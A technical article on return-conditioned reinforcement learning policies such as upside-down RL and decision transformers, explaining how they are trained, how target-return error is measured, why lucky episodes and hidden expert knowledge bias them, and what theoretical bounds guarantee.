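# Do return-conditioned policies achieve the return they are asked for?

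## What a return-conditioned policy is and what it means to hit a target

A return-conditioned policy is a program that chooses actions to reach a score its user has specified in advance. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour in response. Most reinforcement learning aims for the highest score the agent can get. A return-conditioned policy instead takes the score as an input, so the user can ask for 50 points or 200, and the same neural network should play worse or better to match. How closely the achieved score matches the requested one varies a great deal with the task and the data.

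### States, actions and returns

Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state $s$ and the agent picks an action $a$. The agent then receives a numerical reward $r$, and the environment moves to a new state. This move may be random, but its probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

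An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one game or a thousand steps of a simulated robot. Its return is the sum of its rewards, $R = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$. The same policy can get different returns in different episodes, because the environment may be random and the policy may randomize too. The policy's expected return is the probability-weighted average of these returns. A conventional algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

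In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded episodes and cannot experiment. The policy or mixture of policies that produced the recordings is called the behaviour policy, and it may have performed poorly.

### From predicting rewards to predicting actions

Conventional agents mostly learn to predict how much reward an action will bring, and then choose actions by comparing the predictions. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) instead proposes making the reward an input, in the form of a command such as "get so much reward within so much time", and the action the output. The agent can learn from any stretch of past experience, because each one shows a way to obey some command. If the agent collected 7 points between step 20 and step 30, what it did at step 20 is an example of how to start collecting 7 points in ten steps. Schmidhuber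 estimates that a single run of 1,000 steps supplies about half a million such examples.

*Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) turned the proposal into a working algorithm. The agent first trains on random episodes. It then receives commands for returns at or somewhat above the average of its best episodes so far, acts on them, adds the new episodes to its memory and trains again.

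Kumar, Peng and Levine developed nearly the same method at the same time in *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019), and their explanation is perhaps the clearest. An episode with a mediocre return demonstrates how to get that return, even though it is a bad demonstration of how to maximize reward. Paster, McIlraith and Ba pointed out in *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) that this doesn't hold when the return was due to luck. Kumar and colleagues also tried conditioning on the advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than the usual result from that state. This worked better than conditioning on the return, but both variants performed well below the best reinforcement learning methods of the time.

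The idea became popular in its offline form. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models. Its input is a sequence of the returns still to come, states and actions from the last few dozen steps, and it predicts the next action much as a language model predicts the next word. The paper's introductory example is a route-finding task on a graph, where every step short of the goal gives a reward of −1. Although the model was trained only on random walks, it produced shortest paths when given the highest possible return at each node as its target.

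The transformer may not matter much. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a small ordinary network, which Emmons and colleagues trained to predict actions from the current state and a desired return, equalled the decision transformer on most simulated-robot tasks. In video games, though, a longer history can help a good deal. When Chen and colleagues cut their model's memory to a single step, its score on the Atari game Breakout fell from 267.5 to 73.9, on a scale where a professional player scores 100. With or without a long history, all policies in this family take a return as input.

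### Training and running the policy

Training begins by labelling the data. For each step $t$ of each recorded episode, a program adds up the rewards from that step to the end, $\hat R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$. The network $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, then learns to predict the action that the behaviour policy took, given the state and this label. It does so by minimizing

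$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, \hat R_t),$$

summed over all episodes. The loss is small when the network gives high probability to the actions in the recordings. Where actions are continuous, such as the torques on a robot's joints, Chen and colleagues use the squared difference between predicted and recorded action.

Among the recorded episodes that passed through state $s$ and went on to collect $R$, the agent chose action $a$ at that point in some fraction of them. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the policy chooses $a$ with a probability equal to that fraction. Srivastava and colleagues write out this formula for their version. If 40 episodes match and the agent turned left in 30 of them, the policy turns left with probability 0.75. In practice most combinations of state and return occur rarely or never in the data, so the network can't rely on counts and has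 to interpolate from similar cases.

At run time there is no recorded future to sum up, and the user supplies the number:

1. The user chooses a target return $z$. The return-to-go $g$, the part of the target still to be collected, starts at $z$.
2. The policy reads the current state and $g$ and outputs an action.
3. The environment pays a reward $r$ and moves to a new state.
4. The program subtracts the reward, so that the new return-to-go is $g - r$.
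5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the episode ends.

Subtracting the reward already collected from the target defines the input the same way as the training labels, which measured reward from the current step onwards. If an agent has collected 30 of its 50 target points, its input becomes 20, the label for training steps with 20 points still to come.

Srivastava and colleagues give a toy environment. In the starting state, action $a_2$ gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Action $a_1$ gives a reward of 2 and leads to a second state, where the only action, $a_3$, gives a reward of $-1$ and ends the episode. Upside-down reinforcement learning also takes a number of steps as input, so suppose the command is a return of 1 in two steps. The agent takes $a_1$, because the only recorded route that fits the command starts that way. The reward is 2, so the return-to-go drops to $1 - 2 = -1$, with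 one step left. In the second state, the recorded episodes that collected $-1$ in one step took $a_3$, so the agent does too and finishes with a return-to-go of 0. If the command didn't include the number of steps, both routes would fit a return of 1, and the policy would pick between them at random and hit the target either way.

The miss is the target return minus the return the agent has collected by the end of the episode. It is positive if the agent fell short and negative if it collected too much. Both are errors because the plain command specifies an exact return, so with a target of 50, a return of 60 is as wrong as a return of 40. Schmidhuber provides a separate switch for commands of the form "more than this" and trains it on different examples.

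Subtracting a negative reward from the return-to-go raises it, sometimes above any return the agent could still earn. Srivastava and colleagues therefore cap the return-to-go during evaluation at an estimate of the highest achievable return. Among common test environments, they saw this problem only in LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game.

### Why anyone wants an exact score

Hitting a target return is useful when the best player is not the right one. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (Tanaka, Abe and colleagues, 2024) lists cases of this. A game or a teaching program needs opponents for beginners as well as for experts. A simulated crowd looks wrong if everybody is equally competent. In animation, if the reward is forward speed, a low target should produce walking and a high one running. The usual alternatives are clumsy. A developer can redesign the rewards and retrain for every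 skill level, or save copies of the agent during training and test each one to learn how strong it is.

*Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives medicine as another example, where a treatment policy may have to weigh benefit against the risk of side effects, and how much risk it should take depends on the patient. Another motive, from AI safety, is the hope for an agent that gets enough return without trying to maximize it.

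A policy can respond to the target without being useful for any of these purposes. *Auditing Return Conditioning as a Control Knob* (2026), a study of decision transformers that recommend items to users, warns that the predicted actions may change with the target input only because of a correlation in the logged data, so one still has to check the reward.

### Measuring the miss

The natural way to check whether a policy hits its targets is to run it at many targets and plot the achieved return against the requested one. A perfectly reliable policy produces a curve that lies on the diagonal, and a flat line means the request makes no difference.

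Srivastava and colleagues drew such a curve for a LunarLander agent, averaging 100 episodes at each target, and found a correlation of about 0.98 between desired and obtained returns. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the agent hit its targets, because an agent that always delivered half the requested return would have a correlation of 1. Chen and colleagues also reported high correlations on every task they plotted. On some tasks, including the Atari game Pong and two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker, the curve almost coincided with the diagonal.

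Later measurements are less favorable, and they vary with the training data and the range of targets requested. Tanaka and colleagues tested the decision transformer at seven targets spread over most of the range of returns in each dataset, and rescaled returns so that the lowest target was 0 and the highest was 100. The model missed its target by an average of 7.2 points on HalfCheetah recordings that cover an agent's whole training, the kind of data behind Chen and colleagues' curve. The average miss was 36.9 points on recordings from a single mediocre policy.

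Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, reused the apprenticeship data but asked for returns across the full range of the benchmark. They found a typical miss of 30.9 for the same method. The two groups scale and average their errors differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the wider range of requests probably accounts for much of the gap. A single figure for a policy's reliability is therefore hard to interpret without the list of targets used to measure it.

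Even for a single target, we can measure more than one thing. Here $G_z$ is the return the policy collects in an episode when the user asks for $z$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance.

- **Per-episode error** is $\mathbb{E}\,|z - G_z|$, the expected size of the miss in a single episode. Tanaka and colleagues state their goal in this form.
- **Error in the mean** is $|z - \mathbb{E}[G_z]|$, the distance between the target and the average return. Yang and Zhang estimate it from 30 episodes per target and combine the targets into one root-mean-square figure.
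- **Best average return** is the largest value of $\mathbb{E}[G_z]$ at any target. Benchmark tables usually report something close to it, the average score at one ambitious target.

A policy's best average return doesn't measure how closely it hits the targets it is given. Yang and Zhang report results for QT, a method that modifies the decision transformer to favour actions with high estimated value. On one set of recordings of the Walker robot, QT scored 112.6 and the plain decision transformer scored 108.1, where 100 is the level of an expert. But QT's error across the range of targets was 63.7, compared with 18.9 for the plain decision transformer, so QT is the better choice for a user who wants the robot to walk fast but a poor choice if the user wants it to walk slowly.

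The per-episode error and the error in the mean can come apart just as far, and a coin is enough to show it. Suppose an episode consists of one action, which pays 10 points on heads and nothing on tails, and the user asks for 5. The average return is exactly 5, so the error in the mean is zero. Yet no episode ever pays 5. Each one misses by 5 points, and the per-episode error is 5. The reverse cannot happen, because the per-episode error is never smaller than the error in the mean. With squared misses the relation is exact:

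$$\mathbb{E}\big[(z - G_z)^2\big] = \big(z - \mathbb{E}[G_z]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(G_z).$$

For the coin this reads $25 = 0 + 25$: the whole miss is variance.

Paster and colleagues call a goal consistently achievable only if the expected distance between the goal and the result is zero. When the goal is simply a return, this means every episode must achieve exactly that return. Pei and colleagues instead analyse the expected return of the chosen action, because the return of a single episode also depends on chance events that the action does not determine.

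The right standard depends on the use. A small error in the mean is enough for a game studio that wants beginners to win half their matches over a season, but a doctor with one patient needs a small error in that single episode. If the coin game had a second action that always paid 5, a policy that took it would have the same average return and the same error in the mean as a policy that flipped the coin. Only their per-episode errors would differ.

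## How luck in the training data misleads the policy

If the user of the coin game asks for 10 points, the policy flips the coin, because every recorded episode that scored 10 was a flip that came up heads. A new flip scores 10 only half the time, so the average return is 5. The episodes that match the request leave out every flip that came up tails. This omission is the main reason return-conditioned policies miss their targets in games of chance, and learning the training data perfectly doesn't prevent it.

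### What a perfect learner computes

A perfectly trained policy copies the behaviour policy's choices in the episodes that match the target $z$, and a short formula shows what this involves. Let $\beta(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the behaviour policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. Let $P_\beta(z \mid s, a)$ be the probability that the rest of the episode then brings a return of exactly $z$, if the behaviour policy also makes all the later choices. The probability of seeing both the action and the return is the product of these two numbers. Dividing by $P_\beta(z \mid s)$, the overall probability of collecting $z$ from state $s$, gives the fraction the policy learns:

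$$\pi(a \mid s, z) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(z \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(z \mid s)}.$$

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reasoning from a result back to what may have produced it, to describe the policy that training converges to with unlimited data. This policy takes the behaviour policy's action probabilities and reweights them by how often the target return follows each action. If the target return follows an action twice as often as it follows the behaviour policy's choices overall, that action's probability doubles.

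The formula gives the probability that the agent took each action, given that it collected $z$. The user wants to know what the agent should do to collect $z$, and the two answers can differ. An action that seldom leads to $z$ can still get a high probability if the behaviour policy took it often enough. The action's other possible returns don't affect this probability. If a gamble returns $z$ half the time, its probability is the same whether it loses one point or a thousand the rest of the time.

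This does no harm if every action always has the same result, because an action that led to $z$ in one recording can then lead to $z$ again, as long as the policy makes suitable choices afterwards. When an action's results depend on chance, the recordings with return $z$ are a biased sample of those results.

### The gambling example

Paster and colleagues show the bias in a one-step game with three actions. A big gamble gives a reward of 5 or −15 with equal probability, for an average of −5. A small gamble gives 1 or −6 with equal probability, for an average of −2.5. A safe action always gives 1. The behaviour policy took each action a third of the time.

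Suppose there are 600 recordings, 200 of each action, and the user asks for a return of 1. All 200 safe episodes match this request, and so do the 100 small gambles that won. The policy therefore takes the safe action with probability 200/300 and the small gamble with probability 100/300. Its average return is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot(-2.5) \approx -0.17.$$

The user asked for a return of 1, and an action that always returns exactly 1 was available. The policy still gambles in a third of its episodes because the 100 small gambles that lost 6 points are labeled −6, so they don't affect what it does at a target of 1.

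The same calculation for the other returns in the data gives the following results. The target error is the target minus the average return.

| Target return | What the policy does | Average return | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | big gamble | −5 | 10 |
| 1 | safe action (2/3), small gamble (1/3) | −0.17 | 1.17 |
| −6 | small gamble | −2.5 | −3.5 |
| −15 | big gamble | −5 | −10 |

Luck in the training data makes the agent fall short of high targets, but it also makes the agent exceed low ones. Only small gambles lost exactly 6 points in the data, so the agent always takes a small gamble when asked for −6. Half of these gambles win, so the average return is −2.5, which is 3.5 points above the request.

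Raising the target from 1 to 5 lowers the average return from −0.17 to −5. The policy behaves the same way at targets of 5 and −15, the best and worst returns in the data, because both come only from the big gamble.

Some of these misses are unavoidable. No policy can average more than 1 or less than −5 in this game, so any policy must miss the targets 5, −6 and −15 on average. At −6 and −15, the policy picks the action with the smallest per-episode error, but at 5 it picks the big gamble, which misses by 20 points half the time, or 10 on average. The safe action would miss by 4 points every time. The target of 1 is the clearest failure, since the safe action would have hit it in every episode.

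The size of the error depends on the behaviour policy that produced the data. Suppose that policy had taken the small gamble 80% of the time and each of the other actions 10% of the time. Winning small gambles would then make up 40% of all episodes and safe episodes 10%, so a request for a return of 1 would lead to the small gamble four times out of five. The average return would drop to −1.8, even though the game and the target are unchanged.

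Real networks behave roughly as the formula predicts. Paster and colleagues trained a decision transformer on 100,000 steps of random play. The highest average return it achieved for any target was −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.24 across three training runs. Conservative Q-learning, a conventional offline method that estimates the value of each action, found the safe action and scored 1 in all three runs.

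### Asking for less

A return-conditioned policy can fall short because the user asked for too much. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two actions. One has a 1% chance of returning 100 and otherwise returns nothing, and the other always returns 10. If the user asks for 100, the policy always takes the first action, because nothing else in the data ever returned 100. Its average return is then 1, whereas a user who asks for 10 gets 10 every time. Yang and colleagues call a policy inconsistent when its expected return is far from the return it was conditioned on.

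A user who needs a return of exactly 100 and has no use for 10 should take the 1% chance. The policy is then acting correctly, but the requested return of 100 is a very misleading forecast of the return it will get.

Lucky episodes can also mislead a policy in longer tasks. In an example from *ACT* (2023), an agent has to cross a grid to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. The most successful episodes took the shortest path, so they have the highest return-to-go labels. A decision transformer trained on these labels heads straight for the goal, although this is risky. Labels based on the average result of each action avoid the problem, because the average includes the episodes that went wrong.

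Asking for a lower return doesn't always work. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a choice between two arms of a slot machine, each of which pays either 1 or 0. The good arm pays 1 with probability $1 - p$ and the poor arm with probability $p$, where $p$ is small. The behaviour policy pulled the good arm with probability only $p$.

Take $p = 0.1$ and 1,000 recordings. The behaviour policy pulled the good arm 100 times and won 90 times. It pulled the poor arm 900 times and also won 90 times. Of the 180 episodes with a return of 1, half used each arm. So at a target of 1 the policy pulls each arm half the time, and it earns

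$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0.1 = 0.5.$$

This is better than the behaviour policy, which averaged 0.18, but the good arm alone would earn 0.9.

The only other return in the data is 0. There were 10 losses on the good arm and 810 on the poor arm, so a policy asked for 0 chooses the poor arm almost every time and earns about 0.11 on average. A user could request 0.9, the true average of the good arm, but no episode ever returned 0.9. The formula then becomes zero divided by zero, and a neural network would still output something, but its training doesn't determine what. So no target makes a perfect learner choose the good arm reliably.

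Most of the loss here occurs because the behaviour policy pulled the poor arm more often than the good one. If it had pulled both arms equally often, a policy trained on its data and given a target of 1 would choose the good arm 90% of the time and earn 0.82 on average. The rest of the loss comes from lucky wins on the poor arm in the training data.

Making the environment more predictable doesn't help if the data get worse at the same rate. With $p = 0.01$, the arms give their usual result 99% of the time, but the behaviour policy pulls the good arm in only 1% of episodes. Each arm again accounts for half the wins, so the return-conditioned policy still earns 0.5, while always pulling the good arm would earn 0.99. This is why Brandfonbrener and colleagues' error bound for near-deterministic environments also depends on coverage, which is how often the requested return occurs in the data.

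### Why more data does not help

These calculations assume unlimited data. In the gambling game, a network trained on few recordings may estimate the probability of the small gamble at a target of 1 as 0.2 or 0.5. With more recordings, the estimate settles on one third. The policy should never take the small gamble at this target, so more data does not remove the error. A larger network does not remove it either, because it fits the same fractions more closely.

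Paster and colleagues tested this on a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle in which the player slides numbered tiles and merges equal ones while new tiles appear at random. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it makes a 128 tile and nothing otherwise, so its average return is its probability of winning. The training games came from both a random player and an expert program. A return-conditioned agent won somewhat under 60% of its games with the target return that worked best. Increasing the training data from 250,000 to 5 million steps did not improve its win rate.

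The recordings contained enough information to do better. The group's own method, ESPER, labels each episode with the average return of similar episodes, and it won 81% of games using the same data.

A rough calculation suggests how lucky wins hold the return-conditioned agent back. ESPER could produce win rates from about 30% to about 80%, which match the levels of the two recorded players. Suppose each player supplied half the games. The expert then accounts for 80 of every 110 wins, or 73%, and the random player for the other 27%. An agent that imitated the player of a randomly chosen winning game would win

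$$0.73 \cdot 0.8 + 0.27 \cdot 0.3 \approx 0.66$$

of its own games. The real agent mixes the two styles move by move, and the actual shares of the data may be different, so this is only indicative. But it gives a figure well below the expert's level, and this figure doesn't depend on the number of recordings.

### The causal reading

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) traces such errors to a confusion between seeing an action and choosing one. In its main example, one of two boxes contains a prize, worth 1, and the other a frog, worth −1. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

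In the recordings, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. A model that imitates the expert will therefore open a box at random and predict with certainty that the prize is in it, when the correct probability is one half. The expert's choice of box is good evidence of where the prize is, but the model's choice is not, because the model chooses without any information about the prize's location.

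Causal inference has a notation for this difference. Let $\theta$ be the location of the prize. Conditioning on the expert's choice of box $a$ gives $P(\theta = a \mid a) = 1$. Statisticians call setting the choice from outside an intervention and write it $\mathrm{do}(a)$. It gives $P(\theta = a \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \tfrac12$, so the location is as uncertain as before. Ortega and colleagues conclude that an agent must treat its own actions as interventions and can learn only from what happens afterwards.

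They extend the argument to goals and returns. Choosing a target is also an action, and a policy that treats the target as an observation draws false conclusions about things the target can't influence. In the gambling game, the big gamble won in every recording with a return of 5. Asking for a return of 5 doesn't change the odds of the next gamble, which are still even, but the policy acts as if the big gamble were certain to win.

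The target itself causes the problem in that game. An imitator given no target would take each action a third of the time and average −2.17, just like the behaviour policy. That return is poor, but predictable from the recordings.

The box example also shows that luck isn't the only cause of the problem. Every recorded episode there has a return of 1, so coverage is perfect, and the expert was never lucky. But a policy with a target of 1 opens a random box and averages 0, because the expert's success depended on knowledge that the policy lacks. Records of human work could easily have the same defect, since doctors and drivers often react to things the data don't contain.

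Policies that read their own past actions, as the decision transformer does, may also mistake those actions for evidence of what an expert knew. Ortega and colleagues modelled an expert playing a slot machine with five arms. The best arm paid 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knew which arm was best and chose it 60% of the time. An imitator that treated its own earlier choices as if the expert had made them took them as evidence of which arm was best, and so tended to repeat them. In two of the three runs they show, it settled on a wrong arm. When the imitator treated its choices as interventions, which are not evidence of which arm is best, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs.

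More recordings don't solve this either. Ortega and colleagues point out that the error remains even if the data contain every possible sequence of actions and observations, because the hidden knowledge still influenced which sequences occurred. They propose training the agent with an expert who reveals what it would have done in the situations the agent gets into. The expert must be available during training, and they describe learning from fixed recordings as an open problem. The error is small when the observations reveal most of what the expert knew, so imitation would work if the boxes were made of glass.

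### Why standard benchmarks hid the problem

Researchers developed return-conditioned policies mainly on simulated robots and Atari games. Paster and colleagues note that these environments are deterministic or close to it. If a sequence of movements once made a simulated robot run fast, the same sequence from the same position will do so again. A high return in the recordings therefore indicates good actions, which the policy can safely copy. Chen and colleagues used environments of this type when they found that achieved returns closely matched requested returns on several tasks.

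Chance events after the policy acts can make the achieved return differ from the requested one. Random starting positions don't cause this problem, because the policy sees the position before it acts. Brandfonbrener and colleagues account for such chance events in their theory, but they ran their benchmark experiments on tasks without random dynamics, so the failures they observed there had other causes, such as high returns being too rare in the data.

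To measure the effect of chance, Paster and colleagues had to create their own tasks. Besides the gambling game and 2048, they used Connect Four, in which players drop pieces into columns and try to line up four. The opponent had a 20% chance of not playing in the rightmost column. Some of the recordings came from a player who put every piece in that column, which wins only if the opponent fails to block it. These lucky wins have the same label as wins through good play. As a result, they report, the return-conditioned agent sometimes plays as if the opponent will fail to block. Their paper gives the agent's best average return as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another, where 1 means winning every game.

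Conversation and driving are also unpredictable, at least from the agent's point of view, so good results on simulated robots are weak evidence of how well a policy would achieve its target returns in either.

Randomness doesn't always cause large errors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports a simulation of a shop that has 20 periods to sell 30 units of perishable stock to a random number of customers. The recorded prices came from a sensible pricing rule with some noise. With a target return of about 184, a small return-conditioned network averaged 186.6 and a decision transformer averaged 185.3. The best possible policy averaged 192.4.

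These target errors are small, but the target probably had little to do with that. The user got about 184 because the shop was already earning about that much. Imitating the recorded prices without a target averaged 186.3. The total over 20 periods depends on so many random sales that a single price hardly changes the probability of reaching the target. The ratio in the Bayes formula is therefore close to 1 for every price, and the policy does roughly what the behaviour policy did.

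The survey also varied the quality of the recordings. When 90% of the recorded prices were random, both return-conditioned policies fell to 86% of the best possible result, while plain imitation stayed at 95% or more.

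## When theory guarantees that the target will be reached

Luck in the training data is most harmful when the requested return is rare, because lucky episodes can then make up a large share of those that achieved it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues formalized this observation by proving that if chance events are rare enough and the requested return is common enough, a perfectly trained policy falls short of its target by no more than a known amount.

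### The guarantee

Suppose every episode has $H$ steps and every reward lies between 0 and 1, so that no return can exceed $H$. The theorem has three conditions:

1. From every starting state, at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the behaviour policy's episodes have exactly the target return. This is the coverage.
2. The environment is near-deterministic. Each action in each state has a usual reward and a usual next state, and anything else happens with probability at most $\epsilon$. The starting state may be random.
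3. The return-to-go falls by each reward the agent receives.

The usual procedure for running these policies already meets the third condition. With unlimited training data, the average return $\mathbb{E}[G_z]$ at target $z$ then satisfies

$$z - \mathbb{E}[G_z] \;\le\; \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

Suppose episodes last 10 steps and one training episode in ten achieved the target, so $H = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. If actions have an unusual result 1% of the time, the bound is $0.01 \cdot 12 \cdot 100 = 12$, which guarantees nothing because no return can exceed 10. If unusual results are ten times rarer, the bound is 1.2, which is a useful guarantee for a target of 8.

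For longer episodes, the environment must be much less random. With 1,000 steps and the same coverage, the bound stays below 1% of the maximum return only if $\epsilon$ is less than about one in 1.2 million, so the theorem is informative for tasks of that length only when the environment is practically deterministic.

### Where each factor comes from

The proof compares each real episode with a scripted one in which the agent takes the same actions and every action has its usual result. An episode can miss the target for two reasons.

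One source of error is luck while the policy is running. Each of the $H$ steps has an unusual result with probability at most $\epsilon$, so the probability of at least one unusual result is at most $\epsilon H$. Unusual results can change the return by at most $H$ in total, so they change the expected return by at most $\epsilon H^2$.

The other reason is that the policy may choose actions that would miss the target even if nothing unusual happened, because those actions sometimes reached it by luck in the training data. Suppose there are 1,000 training episodes, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, so that 100 of them reach the target return. At any one step, something unusual happens in about 10 episodes, and in the worst case all 10 are among those 100. Up to a tenth of the 100, or $\epsilon/\alpha$, may then be misleading at that step. Over $H$ steps this adds up to $\epsilon H/\alpha$.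 The proof adds another $\epsilon H$ because an unusual outcome can also take the agent to a state where it chooses different actions. Each such miss again falls short of the target by at most $H$, which gives $\epsilon H^2(1/\alpha + 1)$.

One factor of $H$ is therefore the number of opportunities for a surprise, and the other is the most return that can be lost to a single surprise. The second factor is often an overestimate, since a robot that stumbles and recovers loses only a few points.

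The dependence on $\epsilon/\alpha$ is not pessimistic. In the slot-machine example with $p = 0.01$, about 2% of the training episodes win, so the bound at a target of 1 is about 0.53, close to the actual shortfall of 0.5. But the examples Brandfonbrener and colleagues use to show that their bound is tight all have a single step, so they don't establish whether the error can grow with the square of the episode length.

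### Overshoot

The theorem limits only how far the average return can fall below the target, so a policy that averaged 9 points when asked for 5 would satisfy the inequality.

The proof gives more than the theorem states. It counts every episode in which the return differs from the target, whether the return is too low or too high. The probability of any miss is at most $\epsilon H(1/\alpha + 2)$, and no miss can be larger than $H$, so the same steps also yield

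$$\mathbb{E}\,|z - G_z| \;\le\; \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

This bounds the per-episode error, including overshoot. In the example with 10 steps, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, at least 88% of episodes achieve exactly the target return.

When rewards are continuous, two runs of a simulated robot almost never have exactly the same return, so the coverage of any particular return is zero and the bound is infinite. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses probability densities instead of probabilities and bounds the error in both directions.

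### Environments without chance

If $\epsilon = 0$, the bound is zero for every target that occurs in the data from the starting state, however rarely. Suppose the target is 7. The policy's first action must be one that some recorded episode took on its way to a return of 7. If that action gives a reward of 2, the agent reaches the same state as that episode did, with a return-to-go of 5. At least one recorded episode therefore collected 5 from there, and the policy can copy its next action. The same holds at every later step, so the return-to-go is 0 when the episode ends.

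The policy may copy its first action from one episode and its second from another. The total return is still 7, because the label on each copied step matches the return that remains to be collected.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, the policy is optimal if the target is the best achievable return from each starting state and that return appears in the data. If the environment is slightly random, some target still brings the policy's average return to within $\epsilon(1/\alpha + 3)H^2$ of the best possible. This target is the return that the best policy would get if every action had its usual result. The theorem assumes that the user knows this target and gives no method for finding it.

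Decision transformers miss their targets even in environments that are close to deterministic. In Yang and Zhang's tests, the typical miss averaged 21.4 points over nine sets of robot recordings. This is consistent with the theory, because the requested returns covered the benchmark's full range, while recordings of a mediocre robot contain few returns near the top. The network also had to learn from limited data.

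### How much data it takes

With $N$ training episodes, the learned policy differs from the one that unlimited data would produce. Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound the resulting loss of average return. Apart from constants, their bound is

$$\frac{C}{\alpha}\,H^2\left[\left(\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}\right)^{1/4} + \sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{fit}}}\right].$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the network can represent, which the proof takes to be finite, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The term $\epsilon_{\text{fit}}$ measures how badly the best of these policies fits the data. The constant $C$ is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the target-seeking policy visits a state to how often the behaviour policy did, so it is large when the target leads the agent to states the behaviour policy rarely visited. The coverage $\alpha$ must now hold in every state,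 for whatever return-to-go the agent has there, not only at the start.

Because of the fourth root, halving this part of the error takes 16 times as many episodes, and reducing it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many. The fourth root arises because the error in the training loss shrinks with the square root of $N$, and converting a small loss into a small difference between action probabilities takes another square root.

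The true rate is probably better. Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, prove a square-root rate for a related problem, in which a transformer learns to imitate the actions of another learning algorithm. At that rate, four times the data halves the error. Their transformer receives no target return, so the result doesn't carry over directly. Their error bound also includes a factor that compares the probabilities of whole sequences of actions and can grow rapidly with the length of the sequences.

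Yang and Zhang bound the target error by adding the loss from limited data to the loss from chance. The version in the main part of their paper omits the chance term, which their appendix includes. Enough data is certain to remove the error only in a deterministic environment, but the version without the chance term suggests that this is true in any environment.

Even with such a guarantee, the amount of data needed can be prohibitive. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task in which the agent first chooses between two branches. On the better branch, a good action earns 1 point, but the behaviour policy takes it only one time in ten. On the worse branch, a good action earns half a point, and the behaviour policy takes it half the time. After a wrong action on either branch, the agent earns no more points.

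To collect $k$ points on the better branch, the behaviour policy must choose well $k$ times in a row, which has probability of about $0.1^k$. On the worse branch it must choose well $2k$ times, which has probability of about $0.25^k$. A return of 5 is therefore almost 100 times as common on the worse branch, so a policy asked for 5 takes that branch. Only a target above $H/2$ rules out the worse branch, because no episode on it can earn that much. With $H = 20$ steps, a return above 10 occurs less than once in ten billion episodes.

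This example is a serious problem for anyone who wants the maximum. It matters less to a user who wants 5 points, because the policy collects exactly 5 on the worse branch. But coverage falls steeply here too. Only about one episode in 2,000 has a return of 5, and each additional point makes the return about four times rarer.

A similar shortage of examples appeared when Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained agents to steer a simulated point across a plane to a goal region in the centre. The 100 recorded episodes were random walks that drifted towards the top right. The researchers labelled them with three different reward rules:

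- The dense rule paid 1 in the goal region and gradually less with distance from it.
- The sparse rule paid 1 in the goal region and nothing elsewhere.
- The "ring of fire" rule paid 1 in the goal region but charged 1 point for each step in a ring around it.

The ring is larger than the goal, so a random walk that reached the goal usually lost more points than it gained. Positive returns were therefore very rare in the data, and the return-conditioned policies never learned to achieve one. They also had difficulty with the sparse rule but did well with the dense rule, although implicit Q-learning, a conventional offline method, did better. The three cases had the same movements and differed only in the distribution of returns.

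### Why the policies cannot combine episodes

Stitching means combining good parts of different episodes into a policy better than any single episode. Return-conditioned policies can switch between episodes, as in the deterministic case above, but in general they can't exceed the returns in their data by doing so.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, prove this for deterministic environments in which the data contain every action in every state. One of their proofs uses two tasks that differ in their rewards but produce the same training data. A two-step version shows how this can happen:

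| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action that pays 1 point at step 1 | right | left |
| Action that pays 1 point at step 2 | left | left |
| Recorded episodes | left–left, right–right | left–right, right–left |
| Return of each episode | 1 | 1 |

In both tasks, the labelled data for step 1 contain "left" and "right", each with a return-to-go of 1. For step 2, they contain "left" with a return-to-go of 1 and "right" with 0. To collect 2 points, the agent must start with "right" in the first task and "left" in the second. A policy that learns only from these labelled steps cannot distinguish the tasks, so it must fail in at least one, however many recordings it has. The return-to-go adds up the rewards of several steps, so it does not show which action earned which reward.

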